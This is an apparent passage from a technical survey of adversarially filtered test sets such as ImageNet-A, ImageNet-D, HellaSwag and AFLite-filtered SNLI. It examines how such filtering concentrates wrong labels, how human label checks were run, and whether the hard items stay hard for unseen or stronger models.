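Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet more gently and without any new images. They used AFLite, which removes the items that simple classifiers predict most reliably, and stopped when 40% of ImageNet remained. The classifiers used features from an EfficientNet-B7 trained on a separate fifth of the data.

EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.4% with ordinary training and test data. After AFLite filtering it scored 63.5%, a drop of 20.9 points with no new generator, backgrounds or image source. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that image classification is "far from solved" even within ImageNet, and connect their result with earlier evidence that classifiers rely on typical poses and texture.

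As with SNLI, AFLite had filtered the training data too, so the drop does not come only from selecting harder test images. Training on a random 40% of ImageNet gave 78.8% accuracy, which suggests that about 5.6 points of the drop come from having less data. The other 15.3 points reflect both a harder test and training on harder, less typical images. Separating these two effects would require scoring a normally trained EfficientNet on the filtered test, a result Le Bras and colleagues do not report.

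That 15.3-point drop is much smaller than the 57-point drop for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet (Failure). The models and their training differ, but we would expect a smaller drop because AFLite leaves many photographs that a good model can classify.

Le Bras and colleagues ran the same comparison on eight networks, four EfficientNets and four ResNets. Each network's accuracy was 15 to 19 points lower with filtered data than with random data, but their accuracy ranking was the same after training on a random 40% as after AFLite. The filter made the test much harder for all of them but gave no evidence that any one was more fragile than its ordinary accuracy suggested.

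## Wrong and ambiguous labels among the images that survive

All the scores so far treat the recorded label as correct, so a filter based on them also keeps mislabelled pictures that the surrogates recognised correctly, such as a tennis racket labelled "plunger".

### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A builder generates 100,000 images, and 1% of them do not show the object in the prompt. No surrogate gives the recorded label for any of these, so all 1,000 survive. The surrogates all fail on only 0.6% of the other 99,000. People then check the survivors and discard 90% of the mislabelled images and none of the others.

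| | Pool | After the filter | After the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 99,000 | 594 | 594 |
| Mislabelled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share mislabelled | 1% | 63% | 14% |

Even after a fairly careful check, wrong labels are 14 times as common as they were in the pool, and a flawless model would score only 86%.

Guo gives a formula for the share after filtering:

share mislabelled among survivors = share mislabelled in the pool × share of mislabelled images that survive ÷ share of all images that survive

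In the example, the mislabelled share of the survivors is 1% × 100% ÷ 1.594%, or 63%. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that every mislabelled image survives. If only 40% of them did, 40% of the survivors would be mislabelled, as would 6% of the images left after the human check.

Guo applied ImageNet-D's selection rule to ImageNet's validation photographs and used Volkov and colleagues' relabelling to decide which labels were wrong. The rule kept 10.8% of the photographs, and 41.4% of those had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the full set. These figures imply that the rule kept about 40% of the mislabelled photographs and 7% of the correctly labelled ones. Models evidently often give the recorded label even when it is wrong, perhaps because the photograph shows something similar to the labelled object or because their training labels contain the same kinds of mistake.

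Wrong labels may explain some, but not all, of the errors on ImageNet (Failure), the photographs that Zhang and colleagues' surrogates all missed. If that set resembles Guo's, a flawless recogniser would score about 59% on it, compared with 89% on all of ImageNet. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11%, so it would also have missed at least four in five of the correctly labelled photographs, although in some of them it may have named a different object that was also there.

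Wrong labels make up a larger share of the surviving images when the pool is easy, because few correctly labelled images survive. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, only 0.8% of the test labels disagree with the most common human answer. Guo's strictest filters on CIFAR-10, built from the most accurate kind of classifier, kept 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. ImageNet-D's pool was easy too, so wrong labels may well have been common among the images that reached the human check.

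Guo also examined the ImageNet photographs that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong. Of these, 61% had wrong labels, and 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. For 71% of all the surviving photographs, at least one classifier named something that annotators had also found in the picture. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which is the kind of image a test-set builder hopes to find.

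A search for label errors would pick out mostly the same photographs. Guo ranked the photographs by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label and took the same number from the bottom. Of these, 58% were mislabelled. The two selections shared 77% of their photographs.

### The human check on ImageNet-D

Graduate students first reviewed the images that passed the filter. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged the quality of the labels.

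The workers saw each image with the name of the intended object and answered two yes-or-no questions, which Zhang and colleagues print in their supplement. One question was whether they could recognise the object, with a warning that its background, texture, material or style might be unusual. The other was whether the thing in the picture could be used as the named object. According to Zhang and colleagues, a yes to either question was enough.

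Each worker practised on two images with the answers supplied, then judged up to 20 images per task. Every task included hidden test images:

- one clear picture of the object, which several models had classified correctly
- one picture of something else, such as a ladle when the question was about a chair
- two pictures that appeared twice, to see whether the worker gave the same answer both times

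Zhang and colleagues discarded the responses of anyone who failed any of these tests. They collected ten annotations per image. In all, 679 qualified workers submitted 1,540 tasks, and the reported agreement was 91.09%.

The question about use makes sense because odd materials can make an object look unlike any real example, and people define many household objects by their use. A chair of an unfamiliar shape is still a chair if someone can sit on it. But many objects can also be used as something else. A large spoon can serve as a ladle, so a worker can truthfully accept a picture of a spoon labelled "ladle". A model that answers "spoon" is then marked wrong, even though "spoon" is the better name.

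Both questions also tell the worker what to look for. Someone who reads the word "plunger" may see a plunger in a picture they would otherwise have called something else, whereas a classifier has to choose from the whole list of categories. Zhang and colleagues wanted each image to fit a single category, but neither question asks whether another category would fit better.

The workers probably did not check every image. At 20 images per task, 1,540 tasks give at most 30,800 annotations, enough for ten on each of 3,080 images, but ImageNet-D has 4,835. The supplement also reports the agreement for "sampled" images, so the rest of the set seems to depend on the students' first pass.

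Zhang and colleagues do not define agreement. If it means the share of sampled images that workers accepted, about 9% failed the check, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they removed those images. If it means how often two workers gave the same answer about an image, the average worker could have said yes about 95% of the time. Neither definition measures how often a person would have chosen the recorded label unprompted.

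If 9% of the images had wrong labels, a flawless model would still score 91%, so the wrong labels would not explain ResNet-101's accuracy of 12.6%. They would matter more for stronger models. MiniGPT-4 missed 28% of ImageNet-D, so up to a third of its errors could be due to wrong labels.

### How well other human checks worked

Guo's audits of released benchmarks covered ImageNet-A, whose images graduate students had chosen by hand, but not ImageNet-D. One annotator examined 200 ImageNet-A images without seeing any model's output. The annotator could decide whether the label was right for 140 of them, and 10% of those were mislabelled, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo ran a similar filter on ImageNet's own photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 categories, with no human check afterwards, 24.1% of the remaining images were mislabelled.

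The students therefore seem to have removed many of the wrongly labeled images that the filter let through, though the two pools were different and the estimate is rough. The share of wrong labels could be from 7% to 37%, depending on how the 60 undecided images are counted.

A label check on ImageNet-Hard, another filtered test set, worked less well. Its builders kept images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops, then removed 2,280 with debatable labels. They estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. About half the images come from ImageNet. Guo looked up most of those in the relabelled data and found that 32% of the images looked up had no correct label among the accepted answers.

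The same contrast appears in tests that ask questions about pictures. VQA v2 includes ten people's answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Guo calls an answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. About 19% of the questions in Guo's sample had disputed answers, compared with 66% of those that six vision-language models all failed. Yet only 10.5% were disputed in AdVQA, a set of questions that had fooled models. Guo had expected a higher share than in VQA v2, and suggests that it may be low because AdVQA's builders removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

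The hard images remain difficult even when their labels are correct. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed. These models averaged 22% accuracy, and about half of their errors were on wrongly labelled photographs. The same models averaged 44% on the 444 photographs confirmed by two separate relabellings to show only the labelled category.

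### Detecting lost objects automatically

Checking labels by hand is slow, but AI judges are not yet a safe substitute. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to flag wrong labels in ImageNet-A, and they agreed on only one of the 14 wrong labels the annotator found.

*CNS-Bench*, which adds effects such as snow to generated pictures in gradual steps, uses image and text similarity instead. To measure how often the object disappeared, it started with pictures that models could recognise before any effect was added. Annotators and automatic checks together found a clear example of the category in 99.6% of the images at the weakest setting and 71% at the strongest. Wrong labels therefore become more common as the effect gets stronger, and a researcher who kept these images would blame the effect for errors on pictures with no recognisable object.

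For the images that automatic checks did not settle, two graduate students each chose between "class", "partial class properties" and "not class". A single "not class" was enough to count the image as having lost its object. The builders used these judgements to test a filter that combines four similarity scores:

- CLIP compares the image with the sentence "A picture of a", followed by the category
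- CLIP compares it with the same sentence plus the name of the effect
- CLIP compares the altered image with the original
- DINOv2 makes the same comparison between images

The filter deletes an image if at least two of the four scores are too low. It caught 88% of the images that had lost their object and wrongly deleted 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only CLIP's comparison with text caught 90% but wrongly deleted 36% of the good ones. In a check of 300 images from the finished benchmark, people found three that did not show the category.

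The builders avoided models trained on ImageNet so that the filter would not favour the classifiers under test. However, they also tested versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and deleting images that these encoders fail to match probably raises their scores. The filter risks making the test too easy, because the images it wrongly deletes tend to be hard ones. This is the opposite of the risk with adversarial filtering.

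A builder could run such a filter on the pool before looking for shared failures. At *CNS-Bench*'s error rates, the filter would cut the number of mislabelled images in the invented pool from 1,000 to 120, and the mislabelled share of the surviving images would fall from 63% to about 19% before any human review. The real share would probably be higher, because the filter would also delete some of the hard images the builder wants. ImageNet-D would also need an unaltered version of each picture, because two of the four scores depend on one.

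### Text that people disagree about

Some labels are ambiguous. In one SNLI pair that survived AFLite, the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the second is "A man giving a speech". The recorded answer is that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, but many readers would say it follows.

Phang and colleagues found that filtering favours items whose labels people disagree about. They used 18 different surrogates to filter the validation sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar collection. Five people had labelled each item in these sets, and an item was included only if at least three of them agreed. The stronger the surrogate, the less the annotators agreed about the items that remained. Agreement was consistently high on the items removed in the first round.

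Smaller sets alone do not explain the decline, because stronger surrogates did not consistently leave fewer items. Phang and colleagues do not determine the cause. The remaining items could be hard enough that people make careless mistakes, or they could be ambiguous or mislabelled.

Le Bras and colleagues report the same pattern in human accuracy, which fell from 88.1% on the original SNLI to 82.3% after filtering with an older model, 80.3% with BERT and 77.8% with RoBERTa. The total drop was about 10 points, compared with 30 for RoBERTa. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the filtered data are somewhat harder for people but much harder for models.

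That comparison probably makes people look better than they are. Le Bras and colleagues reused the five original labels instead of having people take the filtered test, so human accuracy appears to be the share of those labels that match the recorded answer. Because at least three of the five had to agree, this figure could not fall below 60%, whereas a model's score can fall to zero. Even so, the human error rate almost doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%.

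### Comparing human scores

Human scores on the filtered sets cannot be compared directly, because the builders measured them in different ways.

| Test set | Human figure | How the builders obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI after AFLite | 77.8% | Individual annotators' original labels |
| ImageNet-A | About 90% | An estimate for graduate students |
| HellaSwag | 95.6% | Majority vote of five workers |
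| ImageNet-D | 91.09% | Undefined agreement on yes-or-no questions |

A majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement. If five people each answer correctly 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Zellers and colleagues based HellaSwag's human accuracy figure on 400 questions, half from video captions and half from WikiHow.

Zellers and colleagues also chose questions that people were more likely to get right. Before any human filtering, people scored only 60% on the questions from video captions. They scored 94% after the researchers had replaced the more realistic wrong endings and kept the questions whose right answer workers were most likely to choose. This selection raises human scores, just as adversarial filtering lowers model scores, so both widen the gap between people and models.

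Hendrycks and colleagues give only an approximate figure for ImageNet-A and do not describe a formal test, but the figure fits well with Guo's audit. If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a person who always recognised the object would score about 90%.

### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

Questions can be flawed even when human accuracy is high. Surge AI, which sells data labelling, reports errors in 36% of HellaSwag's validation questions. In one example, about lacrosse, the ending marked correct has players running "side to side of the ield", and Surge AI prefers one of the endings marked wrong.

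Many faults do not change which answer is best, so people can still score well. Chizhov and colleagues point out that a grammatical mistake in the question or the right ending can make an item harder, while one in a wrong ending can make that ending easier to reject. In response to their audit, they proposed GoldenSwag, which *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as a cleaned subset of HellaSwag.

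### Scoring disagreement instead of deleting it

Deleting every disputed item would also remove some worth keeping. Phang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people had good reasons to disagree about what a sentence implies. They argue that it is a mistake to reduce such answers to one label by majority vote and then score models on plain accuracy. Instead, a builder could collect more annotations for disputed items and score a model on how well it predicts the spread of human answers.

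Suppose 60% of people think the podium sentence is neutral and 40% think it follows. Under ordinary scoring, a model that gives "neutral" 45% and "follows" 55% is wrong, while a model that is 100% sure of "neutral" is right. But the first model's probabilities are closer to people's views, so this method would give it a better score.

Five votes per item are too few to identify the more common answer reliably when people are closely divided. With a true split of 60 to 40, a majority of five people would favour the less common answer almost a third of the time. With 50 votes, roughly the number per image in the CIFAR-10 data that Guo used, that would happen about 6% of the time.

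Scoring the spread of answers suits ambiguous pictures, such as one that could show either a ladle or a large spoon. A picture of a tennis racket labelled "plunger" needs to be relabelled or removed instead. To tell these cases apart, a builder needs to know what people think a picture shows. The answers collected for ImageNet-D don't show this, because workers could only accept or reject the name they were given.

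## Whether the images stay hard for unseen models

Filtering guarantees that the surrogates fail, so the test set is useful only if other models fail on it too. The more a model resembles the surrogates, the worse it does. The least demanding check of whether the images stay hard is therefore to test a newly trained model with the surrogate's architecture. Testing other networks from the same period is more demanding, and testing models that are much stronger or trained on far more data is more demanding still.

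### The same architecture, trained again

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because they fooled two other ResNet-50s. Almost all of them also fooled the new network, which classified 2.17% correctly, or about 163. Random guessing among the 200 categories would get about 38 right.

The overlap is larger than in Wiles and colleagues' experiment with generated images. There, a retrained ResNet-50 ranked the correct label among its top three for 22% of the images the first ResNet-50 had missed. Part of the difference comes from the top-three scoring, which is more lenient. ImageNet-A's stricter filter probably matters too, since a photograph would rarely pass it because of a single chance mistake.

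Some other ways of training the same architecture helped a little, but adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny deliberate alterations, lowered the score to 1.68%. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, gave 7.3%, the best result among the data augmentation methods. Training first on ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, gave 11.41%.

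Another of these experiments tried to make the errors overlap less. Earlier research had suggested that networks trained to recognise scenes learn more detectors for objects and fewer for textures than networks trained on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, before training it on ImageNet. It scored 1.56%, so training on scenes first had not changed which photographs it got wrong.

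They also trained the new ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 30 photographs per category. It still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. The photographs that survived the filter evidently share no cue that a network can learn from a few thousand examples. ImageNet-D may differ, since extra training on easy generated images did help a ResNet-18 there, though that network had far more images to learn from.

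For ImageNet-D, the corresponding result is the 10.22% that Zhang and colleagues report, without explanation, for an ordinary ResNet-50. That score falls between those of ResNet-34 (9.68%) and ResNet-101 (12.64%), neither of which was used in the filtering. If this ResNet-50 was trained separately from the surrogate, sharing the surrogate's architecture doesn't seem to have lowered its score. But it may have been the surrogate itself, so the result is poor evidence either way.

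### Other classifiers of the same period

Hendrycks and colleagues tested ImageNet-A on about two dozen other networks, all trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of ImageNet's own photographs of the 200 categories in ImageNet-A.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.15% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
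| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 did exactly as badly as the retrained ResNet-50, although it connects its layers quite differently, so the photographs' difficulty does not depend on a quirk of the ResNet design. Weaker networks such as AlexNet also failed on the photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this was not guaranteed, because an earlier experiment with text had found that the weaker model GPT did not reliably fail on questions that BERT got wrong.

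Newer designs scored higher. Res2Net-50, which modifies ResNet-50's building blocks so that each combines features at several scales, scored almost seven times as high as the retrained ResNet-50. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 13 times as high, at 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues still count this as transfer, since it is more than 60 points below the score expected on ordinary photographs. They also suggest that DeiT's training may partly explain its higher score, because it includes Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images. Mixup alone had raised ResNet-50's score by about four points.

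On ImageNet-D, the 17 supervised networks that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 7.4% (VGG11) and 14.4% (ResNet-152). The three CLIP models that had not been surrogates scored higher, with 21.96% for the ResNet-101 version, 21.61% for ViT-B/32 and 21.90% for ViT-B/16.

That tie is odd because ViT-B/16 beat the other two models by at least 11 points on ObjectNet's unfiltered photographs. One possible reason is that its mistakes are more like those of the surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14, so the filter removed more of the images that ViT-B/16 could recognise. Zhang and colleagues have not published the three models' answers on the unfiltered pool, which would be needed to test this.

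### Scores from a two-way choice

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 only had to choose between the recorded label and the wrong category that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest, so guessing gives 50%. Their scores of 49.65% and 71.96% are therefore not directly comparable with the classifiers' much lower scores.

Having only two options also makes the drops look smaller. If a model recognises a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, so k is twice the score minus 1. For MiniGPT-4, k falls from about 78% on ImageNet to 44% on ImageNet-D, a drop of 34 points compared with the published 17. For LLaVA, the drop grows from 30 to 59 points, similar to the drops for supervised classifiers.

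This correction is rough because the wrong option is the answer that fooled a strong model, so a model that shares CLIP's confusions will choose it more than half the time. CLIP ViT-L/14 itself would score 0% on this test, since it preferred the wrong option on every selected image. The scores for each kind of nuisance suggest that LLaVA shares some of these confusions.

| Model | Background | Texture | Material | All images |
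|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA | 52.9% | 40.5% | 36.3% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.3% | 67.3% | 67.1% | 72.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13B language model | 75.9% | 64.6% | 60.4% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B language model | 68.8% | 46.7% | 54.1% | 64.8% |

LLaVA's 36.3% accuracy on the 573 material images is far too low to be due to chance. It chose CLIP's wrong answer almost two times in three. Mistakes inherited from its CLIP encoder are a likely cause, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder of another surrogate, CLIP ViT-L/14-336px, and scored 67.1% on the same images. That encoder's output must contain enough information to name many of these objects, even though CLIP gets them wrong when it matches images to category names.

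Zhang and colleagues say that LLaVA-NeXT did worse on ImageNet-D than the older LLaVA-1.5, despite beating it on other tests, and take this as a sign that ImageNet-D measures something distinctive. They are referring to the LLaVA-NeXT version with the larger language model. The smaller version, which appears only in the supplement, scored slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5.

The filter seems to have been less effective against vision-language models than against classifiers. Stylized-ImageNet is an older test that repaints photographs with the textures of other pictures, and its images weren't filtered with any model. Yet all five vision-language models except the original LLaVA scored lower on it than on ImageNet-D.

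### The knee in the curve

The clearest evidence about stronger models comes from Taori and colleagues, who compared models' accuracy on ImageNet-A with their accuracy on ordinary photographs. ImageNet-A scores stay near chance up to ResNet-50's accuracy, then rise by at least eight points for each extra point on ordinary photographs. They therefore fitted two straight lines that meet at ResNet-50. The second line is steep because a network slightly better than ResNet-50 gains on exactly the photographs that the filter kept.

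Accuracy on hard images can rise steeply from one model to another. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared an ordinary ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet-101, with networks that Facebook had trained first on about a billion Instagram photographs with noisy labels and then on ImageNet.

| Network | Main training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
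| ResNeXt-101, 32×8d | ImageNet | 79.3% | 10.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, 32×8d | Instagram | 82.2% | 45.4% |
| ResNeXt-101, 32×16d | Instagram | 84.2% | 53.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, 32×32d | Instagram | 85.1% | 58.1% |
| ResNeXt-101, 32×48d | Instagram | 85.4% | 61.0% |

The models in the first two rows have the same architecture, so the extra data accounts for the whole difference between them, which is 2.9 points on ImageNet and 35.2 on ImageNet-A. From the first row to the last, the ImageNet-A score rose by 8.3 points for each point gained on ImageNet. That is close to Taori and colleagues' figure, although Orhan's ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 categories.

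The size of the effect also fits the smaller experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues. Training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 12 times as many images as the standard training set, raised ResNet-50's score by 9 points. Training on the Instagram collection, which is roughly 800 times as large as the standard set, raised ResNeXt-101's score by 35 points. Both gains are about 10 points for each tenfold increase in data, though the networks and labels were different.

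Orhan's results appeared in December 2019, five months after ImageNet-A, but Facebook's researchers had already described in 2018 how they trained these networks. The photographs were therefore hard for the kind of network most researchers used at the time, which was trained on ImageNet alone, but never for every model.

ImageNet-D's published scores show no such climb. Across the 17 supervised networks, a one-point difference in ImageNet accuracy goes with a difference of only about a quarter of a point on ImageNet-D. The same pattern would appear if scores stayed nearly flat up to some level of ImageNet accuracy and then rose sharply. None of the 17 matched the 74.6% that CLIP ViT-L/14, a surrogate, scored on ImageNet. Separately, Zhang and colleagues found that pretraining ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on a larger version of ImageNet improved its accuracy on all three kinds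 of nuisance in ImageNet-D, most of all on backgrounds. The published results do not extend far enough to show whether such a rise occurs.

### How BERT overtook SWAG

SWAG became easy even faster than ImageNet-A did. The best early score was 59%, from a model that used ELMo, an older method of turning words into numbers according to their context. Two months later BERT scored 86%, slightly above the 85% that Taori and colleagues give for a human expert.

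Zellers and colleagues found that BERT beat the previous best score on SWAG after training on only 64 questions, whereas the ELMo model had needed the full training set. BERT needed more than 16,000 questions to approach human accuracy. The researchers infer that BERT lacked the relevant common sense before this training and learned the stylistic cues that give away SWAG's answers during it.

A test on their next benchmark, HellaSwag, supports this. After training on SWAG, BERT-Large scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. Both benchmarks ask what happens next in a short scene, and both draw on the same collection of video captions. HellaSwag also includes questions from WikiHow, which SWAG does not, and on those the model scored 28%. A model that had learned to predict everyday events should have done better.

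The other models also did badly on HellaSwag, which was filtered using BERT-Large. The ELMo model scored 33.3%, down from 59% on SWAG, and GPT scored 41.7%. Zellers and colleagues write that making the questions adversarial for BERT seemed to make them adversarial for every other model.

BERT-Large still had the top score, so the experiment tested transfer only to weaker models. Zellers and colleagues recognised this and tried to estimate how a future model would do by filtering with weaker surrogates and then testing BERT-Large. Filtering with SWAG's old stylistic surrogates barely lowered BERT-Large's score. BERT-Large scored 63% when the filter was BERT-Base, which the researchers took as a sign that a stronger model would improve on HellaSwag without solving it.

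They also plotted scores against the computing time used to train each model and extended the trend line. By that estimate, reaching human accuracy would take a billion hours on a single graphics card of the time, or more than 100,000 years, unless algorithms improved. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3%, close to the human score of 95.6%.

### Eighteen surrogates compared

ImageNet-A and SWAG each had one set of surrogates, so neither can show how the choice of surrogate affects the result. Phang and colleagues varied that choice across 18 language models, from small versions of RoBERTa trained on very little text to DeBERTa, a Microsoft model family that was among the strongest of the time. They filtered four tests with each model in turn as the surrogate, then scored all 18 models on every filtered version.

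The tests were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Phang and colleagues trained the surrogates on only a small part of each task's training data, and separately trained the copies used as targets on all of it. Even when the same model served as both surrogate and target, the two copies shared only their pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text that comes before training for a task. They averaged the results over several runs of both the training and the filter.

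Stronger surrogates produced harder tests for nearly all models. On MultiNLI, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. Scores fell less on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed well above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tests were harder to begin with, so the filter had fewer easy questions to remove.

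The weakest models were a partial exception. On three of the four tests, their scores rose slightly as the surrogates became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on rules of thumb. Filtering with a weak surrogate keeps the questions on which those rules fail, so another weak model can score below chance. A stronger surrogate answers some of those questions correctly, so the filter removes them.

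This exception matters for any claim that filtered items stay hard for weaker models. Filtering by a strong surrogate collects the questions that are hardest for models of about its own strength. A weaker model will also miss many of these questions, but they are not the hardest ones for every model.

#### Unstable rankings

Researchers often use a test set to decide which of two models is better, and the filter did more damage to these rankings. The order of the 18 models changed with the surrogate used. The strongest surrogates scrambled it badly on SNLI and MultiNLI, while on the common-sense tests better models still tended to rank higher.

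One explanation is that the filter is biased against some models. Phang and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve bias. As the filter removes more of what models can answer, their scores approach chance and bunch together, so small chance differences decide the order. With the strongest surrogates, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45% on SNLI and MultiNLI.

A rough calculation supports this second explanation. If 1,000 questions survive the filter and a model would answer 40% of such questions correctly, chance differences in which questions survive move its score by about 1.5 points either way. Eighteen models spread over ten points are about 0.6 points apart on average, so models with adjacent ranks would often swap places even if the filter affected every model equally.

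#### The penalty for sharing a surrogate's pretraining

Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered using a surrogate that came from the same pretrained model. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly all dropped several places, and none rose. Noise cannot explain this pattern, because random shuffling would have moved some of the weaker and middling models up.

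Tests that people write against a live model show a similar penalty. Phang and colleagues trained their models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance. Most other models scored at about chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. Phang and colleagues treat this as a hint rather than a firm result because the 18 models included only two that these tests were written to fool.

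The evidence for such a penalty in image sets is mixed. On ImageNet-A, the retrained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 scored the same, but both were so close to zero that a penalty would hardly be visible. On ImageNet-D, one comparison suggests a penalty. Wide ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with broader layers, beats the much older VGG16 by 8 points on ImageNet and 7 on ObjectNet, but scores 9.3% on ImageNet-D to VGG16's 10.5%. But ResNet-152, also a close relative of the surrogate, had the highest score of any supervised network.

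Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several different models at once might spread the penalty more evenly. ImageNet-D uses four surrogates, but three of them are versions of CLIP. Its filter has therefore probably affected CLIP models and unrelated models differently, which would bias comparisons between them.

### Recent scores

Researchers still use ImageNet-A, though its photographs are no longer very hard for large models. *IronViT* (2026), a paper on general-purpose image encoders, includes it among four ImageNet variants that test how models cope with unfamiliar pictures, but leaves out ImageNet-D. InternVL-C, from the first generation of the InternVL family of vision-language models, scores 83.8% on ImageNet-A without training on labelled examples of the task, according to InternVL's documentation.

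InternVL-C scored slightly lower on ImageNet itself, at 83.2%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and ImageNet-A has only 200. Ordinary classifiers get 90% of ImageNet's photographs of those 200 categories right, so InternVL-C would probably score well above 90% on them. Its accuracy therefore drops by perhaps ten points on ImageNet-A, compared with almost 90 for ResNet-50. Some of its remaining errors must come from wrong labels, which affect about 10% of the photographs, according to Guo's audit.

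HellaSwag is also still in use. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the language model Metis-1.6, gives HellaSwag scores for 11 openly available models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They range from 66.5% to 81.0%, so even the lowest is almost 20 points above BERT-Large's 47.3%. HellaSwag also separates the models' scores much less than GSM8K-Platinum, a set of school mathematics problems on which the same 11 range from 24% to 89%.

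Chizhov and colleagues' experiment without the questions suggests that some of the improvement in HellaSwag scores since 2019 may come from models recognising real endings, as BERT did on SWAG, rather than from better common sense.

There are few newer results for ImageNet-D. Sahota reported in 2025 that AIMv2, an image encoder from Apple, does better on it than CLIP. But three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, so a newer encoder with different training had a good chance of beating them regardless of how good it really was.

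### Shared weakness or temporary difficulty

Hendrycks and colleagues take reliable transfer to unseen networks as proof that vision models share weaknesses. Taori and colleagues conclude from ImageNet-A and SWAG that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first is based mostly on networks no stronger than the surrogates and the second on stronger ones.

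The original weakness on ImageNet-A could have been real despite the rapid recovery, because training on a billion photographs could have fixed it. If it did, models should also have improved on difficult photographs that no model had filtered, and they have. On ObjectNet, the supervised ResNet-101 scored 32%, CLIP ViT-L/14 67%, and InternVL-C 80.6%. Differences in the lists of category names may account for some of this gain, but hardly for all 48 points. Newer models are better at recognising objects in unusual positions and places.

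The accuracy gap on ImageNetV2, a close copy of ImageNet, has closed more slowly than the gap on ImageNet-A. In 2019, models scored about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and InternVL-C still scores 5.9 points lower, with the same 1,000 categories in both tests. The gap on this mild test has roughly halved, while the gap on ImageNet-A has shrunk by almost nine tenths. If ImageNet-A's scores had measured only how badly networks cope with new photographs, the two gaps should have closed at more similar rates. The comparison is imperfect because some of the remaining gap on ImageNetV2 may come from unclear pictures that no model can get right. But it fits with Taori and colleagues' view that the filter made the first drop larger and the recovery faster.

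Their claim fits the evidence better than the other one, provided that "class" means strength and training data rather than architecture. DenseNet-121 failed as badly as ResNet-50 despite its different design. The Instagram ResNeXt-101 scored more than four times as high as the ordinary ResNeXt-101, which has the same architecture.

ImageNet-D should be hard for all 20 classifiers on Zhang and colleagues' list, because none matches CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and none had anything like the training data of current models. Their low scores are good evidence that the surrogates' failures carry over to comparable models. Finding out whether the images are still hard in 2026 would require scoring a current model on them with all 113 category names to choose from, instead of two.

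## Whether the surviving images reveal shortcuts

A model can miss a cow on a beach because there is no grass, because the cow is tiny or because a boat hides half of it. Only the missing grass would point to a shortcut. The ImageNet-D and ImageNet-A papers present examples, heatmaps and lists of mistakes as evidence that misleading cues contribute to the errors. Other researchers have tested this directly by altering images.

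### What would show reliance on a shortcut

The evidence for a shortcut is strong when changing only the suspected cue changes the model's answer, and the wrong answer is the one the new cue suggests. If a model relies on pasture to identify cows, replacing the grass with sand should make it stop answering "cow" and answer with something found on beaches.

*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) frames the first condition as whether the model would classify the image the same way if one feature, such as the background, were changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example in which making a watermark more visible flips the decision even though the object is unchanged.

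The second condition matters because an edit can cause errors in other ways. For example, clumsy editing might blur the cow's outline, but the wrong answers should then be scattered rather than clustered around things found on beaches.

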